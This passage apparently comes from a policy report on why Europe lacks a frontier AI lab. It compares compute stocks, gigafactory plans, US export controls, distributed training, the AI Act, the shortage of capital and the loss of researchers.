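RAND expects Europe to have 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030, counting confirmed and likely projects, and the United States at least 19.4 million. That would cut the ratio of American to European computing power from 11 to six, but the American figure is a minimum. The world's stock tripled in 2025. If the United States had at least 9 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 and its stock kept growing at about that rate, it passed 19.4 million by about September. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the processors it makes with Google. That is more than twice Europe's whole stock on the most generous estimate above.

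Europe 2031's forecast is gloomier and probably more realistic. It projects that European capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 21 in 2031. Europe's share of the world total rises to 8% in 2028, then falls to just over 5%. Even this forecast assumes that companies build most of what they have announced.

Speed of construction matters more than cheap electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of data centres in different countries. It finds that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, a bigger loss than if its electricity price doubled. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest, and Germany, where builders wait longest, ranks last. Finland, however, would overtake the United States if American projects were delayed by a year. European countries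 therefore differ too much to be treated as one case here.

### Europe 2031 and its critics

Europe 2031 follows an imaginary European Union to 2031, by which time the United States rations its best models by country and Europe has little to bargain with. It proposes that Europe host 15% of the world's AI compute by then, and argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent that hosts so much of their infrastructure. American cloud companies would help build the data centres, and Europe would get guaranteed access to American models in return. Europe 2031 does not expect Europe to compete in language models, and proposes that it put its own effort into robotics and industrial AI.

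A critic who writes on Substack as frederike calculates that, on the scenario's own forecast, 15% is 55 gigawatts, which would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than Germany's electricity consumption in 2024. Most of this capacity would run American models on American clouds. The scenario's plot also undermines the plan, because Washington halves Europe's allocation of computing power in 2029 as a routine response to scarcity, and frederike doubts that any guarantee would survive that. In *Running the Wrong Race*, Orlowski disputes that there is a single race and would rather build on the member states' different strengths, such as Dutch semiconductors and Estonian digital government.

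The critics have the stronger argument about leverage. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June went to Anthropic, and the location of the servers made no difference. Europe could threaten data centres that American companies own there, but it could also lose them. The critique is weaker against the claim that compute is scarce and valuable, since even frederike's alternative of running cheaper open models needs chips in Europe.

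### Can efficiency replace chips?

In January 2025 many Europeans thought DeepSeek had shown that the gap could be closed. The Chinese company released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had appeared in preview four months earlier. DeepSeek published the parameters, and the reported cost was very low. The technical report for V3, the model R1 was built on, gave a figure of 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to meet export rules. That comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

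That sum covers one successful training run. According to the same report, it leaves out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. This omission matters because Epoch finds that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The sum also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, at a cost of more than $1 billion.

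Europe 2031 adds that efficiency and compute multiply each other. A lab with more chips can try more ideas and so finds more efficiency improvements, and when a rival publishes one, the larger lab can apply it to more chips. This is a persuasive explanation of why the leaders stay ahead, but it doesn't show that smaller labs must fall further behind, since they can copy what the leaders discover.

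China is the best test of whether efficiency can make up for a shortage of computing power, and so far it has been enough for Chinese labs to follow closely but not to lead. Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk's broader count puts the number available to Chinese users at about 2.5 million. Several large labs and many other users share that stock, which is about the size of OpenAI's. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and none has taken the lead. On cybersecurity skills, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed models.

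Some of that efficiency comes from training on the output of other companies' models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train on them. Doing the same would be legally risky for a European company.

China's stock of AI chips is perhaps one to four times Europe's, which can't by itself explain why Mistral was 16 months behind in April 2026. Control of the chips is a likelier explanation. Chinese companies own most of the chips that China's labs use, while American cloud companies dominate the European market. A European lab with 100,000 H100-equivalents of its own, a small share of what Europe already has, might do as well as the Chinese labs have.

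### The gigafactories

The EU is trying to close the gap by subsidising large sites. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, which was to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories. Most of the €200 billion was private money that companies said they might invest, and Europe 2031 dismisses much of the rest as repackaged. According to the think tank interface, the original plan was for five sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, four times the size of the EU's existing AI factories. The €20 billion would cover about a third of the capital cost.

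Public money on those terms has to attract twice as much private money. Under the legal proposal the Commission published in July 2025, the EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, participating countries would pay at least as much, and private investors would pay the rest. If everyone paid in full, €60 billion would buy roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the prices implied by Leicht's costing. That is about as many as OpenAI had in 2025, but Europe would get them some years later.

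The guaranteed minimum is much lower. The European Commission invited formal bids for up to seven sites in July 2026, having planned to do so at the end of 2025. Seven sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each would add 700,000, which might nearly double Europe's present stock. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute every year, and Epoch expected about the same growth in 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would end 2026 with about 7 million H100-equivalents, ten times the total for all seven sites, none of which would have opened by then.

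Who gets to use the machines may matter as much as how many there are. Under the 2025 gigafactory proposal, public funders receive computing time in proportion to their contribution, and private partners can sell the rest. Researchers, start-ups and industry will all want some of the public share. Dividing time among many users is sensible for a public facility, but it doesn't suit a frontier lab, which needs tens of thousands of chips for months at a stretch and more for experiments. A gigafactory would help Mistral most if Mistral were a partner in it or rented most of one site.

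Some critics doubt that there will be enough customers. The think tank interface argues that the Commission treats a shortage of compute as the main cause of Europe's weakness in AI, and *Built for Purpose?* (Hess and Sieker, 2025) argues that planning should begin with demand. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* finds little coordination between the EU's spending on infrastructure and its scattered efforts to promote adoption. The worry is reasonable for a general-purpose site, but it would be weaker for one with a frontier lab as its anchor tenant, since labs have so far used all the chips they could get.

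### Training one model at several sites

Europe's compute is also scattered. In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. After every step, which may last a few seconds, they average their corrections to the model. Averaging this often requires extremely fast connections, so labs have usually put the chips in one place.

Distributed training makes the sites talk less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy for perhaps 500 steps. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved and update a shared model:

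new parameters = old parameters − *s* × average of (old parameters − each site's parameters)

If the step size *s* is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' copies. In practice, the method also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site then starts the next round from the shared model.

Exchanging parameters less often saves a lot of time. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If a training step lasts ten seconds, exchanging all the parameters after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time. Exchanging them every 500 steps would add only about 3% to the training time.

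*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a model with 0.6 billion parameters across the public supercomputers LUMI in Finland, Snellius in the Netherlands and Frontier in Tennessee. Each site had its own portion of the data, and machines could join late or leave on schedule. Mistral's Large 4 is over 1,600 times larger, so the test is better evidence about the logistics than about whether training across sites preserves quality at the frontier.

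RAND judges that distributed training would ease two of Europe's three problems. Utilities will more readily supply several medium sites than one enormous one, and more countries could host a share, but the number of chips would stay the same. Running all 123,000 H100-equivalents in RAND's count together for two months, at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations and leave none of those chips for anyone else in Europe during that time. That is ten times as many operations as GPT-4 took, but half of Epoch's speculative figure for Grok 4 in July 2025.

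### Canada and the Gulf

Canada has a smaller version of the European plan. Its December 2024 Sovereign AI Compute Strategy set aside C$2 billion: C$1 billion for public supercomputers, C$700 million to encourage private data centres and C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. If Canada spent the full C$2 billion on equipment, it could buy around 35,000 H100-equivalents. The 2025 federal budget added C$926 million. Cohere received up to C$240 million towards computing capacity at a Canadian data centre operated by the American company CoreWeave. Europe 2031 lists much larger proposals by private developers for Alberta, of 2.4 and 1.2 gigawatts.

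The Gulf states plan to build on an American scale. The Emirati campus that G42 is building is meant to reach 5 gigawatts, which could power about 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, and more with newer chips. Saudi Arabia has announced one project of 1.5 gigawatts and two of 1 gigawatt each. These projects are still plans, and the region is dangerous. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may come to see such sites as targets, and Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy calculate that if war delayed Emirati projects by 18 months, the UAE would drop to fourth in their ranking.

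Much of this capacity is for American tenants. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, point out that a government doesn't control an activity just because it happens on its territory or because the company has its headquarters there. The Emirates could reserve part of the campus for their own lab, but they would still need the US government's permission to buy the chips.

### American chips, Dutch machines

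No middle power makes a competitive substitute for Nvidia's chips, and China can't make enough to replace them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Every plan above therefore depends on American export policy, which has changed repeatedly. For example, Washington extended its licence requirements to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2023, as Lennart Heim recalls in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

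In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten EU members, could buy chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy almost none. All other countries, including the Gulf states, India and the other 17 EU members, faced a default limit of about 50,000 H100-class chips each through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. Under that limit Poland, one of the 17, could not have bought enough chips to fill one gigafactory.

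The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and turned to country-by-country deals. That November it allowed G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Either purchase would equal about two-thirds of the capacity that RAND counts in Europe. In January 2026 it began to consider, case by case, sales to China of the H200, a chip more powerful than the H100. European countries have been able to buy chips throughout, so a ban is a less immediate risk for them than having to ask for US permission.

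Europe's strongest leverage in return is ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. In theory, the Netherlands could use it to slow the whole American build-out of computing power. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026) treats American dependence on European hardware as part of the relationship and calls European unease about its own dependence legitimate.

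The threat to withhold ASML's machines is hard to use. ASML's biggest customers for these machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so a ban would hurt them first, and then everyone who buys Nvidia chips, including Mistral. ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego, and Washington could stop those shipments in response. The Dutch have so far used their export licences mainly to join American restrictions on China. Withholding service and spare parts would take effect sooner than withholding new machines, but factories would still keep printing chips for a while on the machines they have, whereas Washington can cut off access to a model in a day.

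## Whether regulation, scarce capital or the loss of researchers is to blame

European companies have been free to buy Nvidia's chips throughout, so something else must explain why they have so few. The usual explanations are regulation, scarce capital and the loss of researchers to American employers. All three appear in the report that Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank and former Italian prime minister, gave the European Commission in September 2024. Most of the European debate since then has started from his figures.

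### The Draghi report

Draghi argued that Europe's economy had fallen behind America's mainly because of technology. At the launch, according to ANSA (2024), he described a comparison that left the high-tech sector out of the American figures. On that basis, productivity in the EU came out slightly ahead. AI was where he saw the next gap opening:

| | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
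| Foundation models developed since 2017 | 73% | 15% | – |
| Funding for AI start-ups | 61% | 17% | 6% |
| Venture capital invested in AI, 2023 | $68 billion | $15 billion | $8 billion |
| Venture capital funds raised, all sectors | 52% | 40% | 5% |

*The Future of European Competitiveness* (Draghi, 2024) attributes the shortage of venture capital partly to differences in national regulation. A start-up that wants to sell across the EU faces different rules on procurement, tax and company law in each country, so it has weaker prospects than an American one and less use for a large investment. Europeans founded 147 companies between 2008 and 2021 that later reached a value of $1 billion, and 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

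Draghi wanted the EU to enlarge its public supercomputers and give start-ups time on them in return for shares or royalties. He also proposed an optional EU-wide legal form for innovative companies, a research agency like the American DARPA, and easier rules for insurers and pension funds that invest in start-ups. For AI, he recommended specialised models for ten industries, including cars, drugs and robotics. He didn't propose a frontier lab, so carrying out every recommendation might not produce one.

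The EU has carried out between a sixth and a third of the programme, depending on the count. Vasques (2026), in *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows*, reports one tracker's figures of 26% overall and 25% for defence, space and AI together. Institut Montaigne's *Implementing the Draghi Report* (2026) gives 30%, but it counts a recommended fund as complete once legislators have created it, however little money they put in. Díez Catalán, in *The Draghi report, two years on*, gives 16% for full implementation and another 26% for partial, and finds that digital policy is losing momentum.

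The record on AI is worse. Nestoras (2026), in *Competitiveness the European Way*, tracks 27 measures on AI and advanced technology. By the end of 2025 the EU had fully implemented two and partly implemented four, all in areas such as chips, computing and skills. None of the ten measures on common rules, public purchasing and adoption had got beyond "in progress". Lack of money doesn't explain this, since Díez Catalán calculates that 53% of all Draghi's proposals need no new public investment. The DARPA-style agency has made no progress, partly because smaller member states fear that the grants would go elsewhere.

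### What the AI Act asks of a lab

People who blame regulation usually mean the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. What the Act calls "general-purpose" models are roughly what others call foundation models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer of these models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

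According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Mistral's Large 4, at an estimated 2 to 4 × 10²⁵, is almost certainly above the threshold. Draghi criticised the threshold because some leading models had already passed it in 2024. Developers that break the rules can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

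Industry opposed these rules from the start. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus, Siemens, Renault and Heineken, signed an open letter saying the European Parliament's draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. They wanted the law to set broad principles for generative AI and leave the details to a specialist body.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha then lobbied their own governments. In November 2023 a joint paper by France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that the three wanted no penalties at first. A group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from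 the law would be a "historic failure".

The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The Commission offered a compromise that kept stricter rules for more powerful models but weakened the package overall, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The final deal that December kept binding duties and fines. It also exempted open-source models below the threshold from some rules and kept the idea of a code as a voluntary way to show compliance. Mistral later signed that code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

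In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Mistral, ASML, Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Commission refused, and the rules for models took effect in August. But in November it proposed the "digital omnibus", a package that loosens several digital laws. The AI part, which came into force in July 2026, delays the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or medical devices, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into other products (the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*).

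So the executives won a delay for many of Mistral's customers but not for Mistral. The duties on model developers stayed in place, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus also widened the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Stan's *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026) reports that industry complained deregulation was too slow, while digital-rights groups complained it went too far.

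### How much the rules can explain

The Act's defenders can point out that Mistral went from three or four months behind the frontier in July 2024 to eight months behind in May 2025, before the duties on models applied in August 2025. There is also little sign that the Act deterred investors before it took effect. Mistral raised about €1.1 billion between June 2023 and June 2024, while the EU was negotiating and passing the Act.

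The Act also applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, so OpenAI and Google have the same duties there as Mistral. Compliance looks inexpensive compared with training. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives an estimate of €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. Foundation models need different and probably more expensive work, but even if Mistral employed 50 people solely for compliance, at €200,000 each, it would spend €10 million a year, or a third of a percent of its latest funding round.

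Deregulation would not free up much money either. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the wider package to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. If all the savings went to a single lab, they would cover about 1% of Leicht's $500 billion moonshot.

Draghi replies that the AI Act is one of around 100 EU laws aimed at technology. More than 270 regulators enforce these laws in the digital sector alone. Large companies, often American, can spread the cost of lawyers over far more revenue. Limits on storing and processing data also make it harder to assemble large training sets. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, was more worried about uncertainty and urged the EU to settle the Act's details quickly. These arguments are good for ordinary start-ups but weaker for a frontier lab, whose largest costs are chips and staff.

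Other countries offer a rough test of whether regulation is to blame. Britain has no general AI law, Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, Japan's 2025 law imposes no fines, and India relies on voluntary guidelines. None of the four has a frontier lab of its own. China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, including state registration of models offered to the public, yet its labs are the closest behind the American ones.

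The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Britain, Canada, Japan and India have smaller economies than the EU and lack investment on the American scale, which could hide any benefit from lighter rules. Their developers also have to comply with the AI Act if they want European customers. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that repealing the Act would be enough for Europe to sustain a frontier-competitive lab.

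### Capital

The differences in funding are much larger. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round in 2026, about 35 times the €3 billion that Mistral raised that September. The round exceeded all private investment in American AI companies in 2024, which Stanford's AI Index of 2025 put at $109 billion. The same index put private AI investment at $9 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. Computer Weekly calculates that the United States accounted for 80% of private AI investment over the past decade and Europe for barely 6%.

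One reason is that many continental European countries pay pensions largely out of current contributions, so their pension funds have less to invest. *AI Preparedness*, a report by the Brussels think tank CFG, puts EU pension assets at 32% of GDP in 2022, compared with 142% in the United States. EU funds hold 0.018% of their assets in venture capital, and American funds hold 1.9%. Together, these figures imply that pension money in venture capital is worth 0.006% of GDP in the EU and 2.7% in the United States, a ratio of about 470 to one. The ratio is so extreme that the two venture capital shares may come from differently defined groups of funds. But even if the European share were ten times higher, the ratio would be almost 50 to one.

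Changing pension rules would help start-ups in general more than it would help a frontier lab. If EU pension funds invested the same share of their assets in venture capital as American ones do, their venture holdings would total roughly €100 billion across all industries, about as much as OpenAI raised in one round.

CFG also wants common insolvency and supervisory rules, so that an investor in one member state can fund a company in another without hiring a second set of lawyers. Institut Montaigne lists Ireland and Luxembourg, which both have large fund industries, as the main opponents of a single capital market. The AI companies and financiers who offered most of the private money for the EU's InvestAI programme did so on condition that the EU drastically cut technology regulation, reduce bureaucracy, improve skills and harmonise the rules for data centres.

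A lab needs large customers as well as investors. Nestoras finds that European governments run many pilot projects but rarely follow them with systematic purchases. The European Commission's *Funding AI economy* recommends incentives and joint investment schemes to bring in established companies. American labs had the backing of such companies early. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, well before ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic. All three companies could also supply computing power, and Europe has no cloud company of that size. ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral two years after the lab's founding, but had no data centres to offer.

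The EU's newest response is the roughly €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission set up so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. The Swedish investment firm EQT won the contract to manage it in May 2026, and by September the fund was co-leading Mistral's round, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. This helps keep ownership in Europe, since American investors had led Mistral's first three rounds. It does much less to match the scale of American funding, because the entire fund is worth about 5% of OpenAI's round and has to support other companies too.

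American companies also spend far more on infrastructure. The Commission expects Europe's data centre expansion to need €200 billion by 2036, mostly from private investors. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote Europe 2031, says the big American cloud companies spend that much in one quarter of 2026 (Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*).

### Is money the cause or the result?

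Capital crosses borders fairly easily, so a lab short of European investors can raise money elsewhere. Mistral's American backers could have given it far more, but they had better prospects at home, where the leading labs were already turning better models into revenue. ICLE's *Build AI, Don’t Block Access* cites an estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion in late 2025 to over $44 billion the following spring. Mistral hoped to pass $1 billion during the year. An investor with no national preference would have had good reason to choose Anthropic.

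Some of the funding gap is therefore a result of being behind. The gap then puts a lab further behind, because with less revenue it can afford fewer chips for its next model. European money matters most to a lab in this position, since a government or a company such as ASML may accept a lower return for the sake of independence.

The Gulf states offer imperfect evidence that wealth is not enough to build a frontier lab. Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund manages roughly $900 billion, and the Emirates have been training large models since 2023, yet neither country has come close to the frontier. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI. The evidence is imperfect because the Gulf states needed American permission to buy advanced chips and have spent far less on their own models than OpenAI has on its models. They also started with few experienced researchers, unlike Europe.

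### Researchers

The best-known count of AI researchers comes from MacroPolo, an American think tank that traced researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth, about 12% had taken their first degree in Europe and about 12% worked there. China had trained 47% and employed 28%, while the United States had trained 18% and employed 42%. By this count, Europe gained roughly as many top researchers as it lost. China lost far more than it gained, yet still produced the labs closest behind the American ones.

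The data are four years old, and the few dozen people who know how to run a frontier training project matter more than the average across all researchers. For them the pay gap is very large. Leicht budgets $5–8 million a year for each senior researcher, while in 2025 Meta offered some people packages worth more than $100 million. Draghi also warned that the EU produces fewer graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the United States, at 845 per million inhabitants each year compared with 1,106.

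But European companies can also lose researchers who stay in Europe. In December 2024 three researchers left Google DeepMind to open an OpenAI office in Zurich, and about six months later Meta hired all three. A European lab loses the same expertise whether departing researchers work in Switzerland or California, but it has a better chance of hiring them back if they live nearby.

Mistral got its founders this way, after DeepMind and Meta had paid for their experience with large models. Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 and started a company in Paris to build models of the physical world. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, founded a start-up in London. Neither company is trying to copy today's language models, so they are better evidence that Europe can attract founders than that it can staff a conventional frontier lab.

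Much of the shortage of researchers also stems from a lack of capital. Senior researchers want high pay and enough chips to test their ideas, and a lab with more capital can offer both. But even a well-funded lab needs time to build a working team, and the Gulf's results suggest that a country with few researchers needs more than a large budget.

### Which explanation has the best evidence

Scarce capital is the best-supported explanation. The gap between the largest funding rounds is about 35-fold, and it directly affects how many chips a lab can buy and what it can pay researchers. Scarce capital also fits Mistral's history. The company came close to the frontier in mid-2024, when a lab could still do a lot with a billion euros, and fell behind as American spending rose sharply. It probably caught up somewhat with Large 4, which came a year after ASML's investment, when the AI Act's duties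 on models were fully in force. One company's record can't separate the effect of money from that of good engineering, but it is hard to reconcile with regulation being the main cause.

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele also name a lack of European capital as the chief cause, but they do so in passing, in a study of distributed training, so this is informed opinion more than separate evidence. "European capital" is also a little narrow, because American investors were willing to fund Mistral, but it lacked money on OpenAI's scale from any source.

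The loss of researchers is the second most important explanation. It is a constraint at the very top, but Europe has already produced one capable team from the staff of American labs, and China has done better despite a larger net loss of researchers. The AI Act is the least important explanation for Europe's lack of a frontier lab. Regulation more broadly ranks higher, because national rules that divide Europe's markets and keep pension money out of start-ups help make capital scarce.
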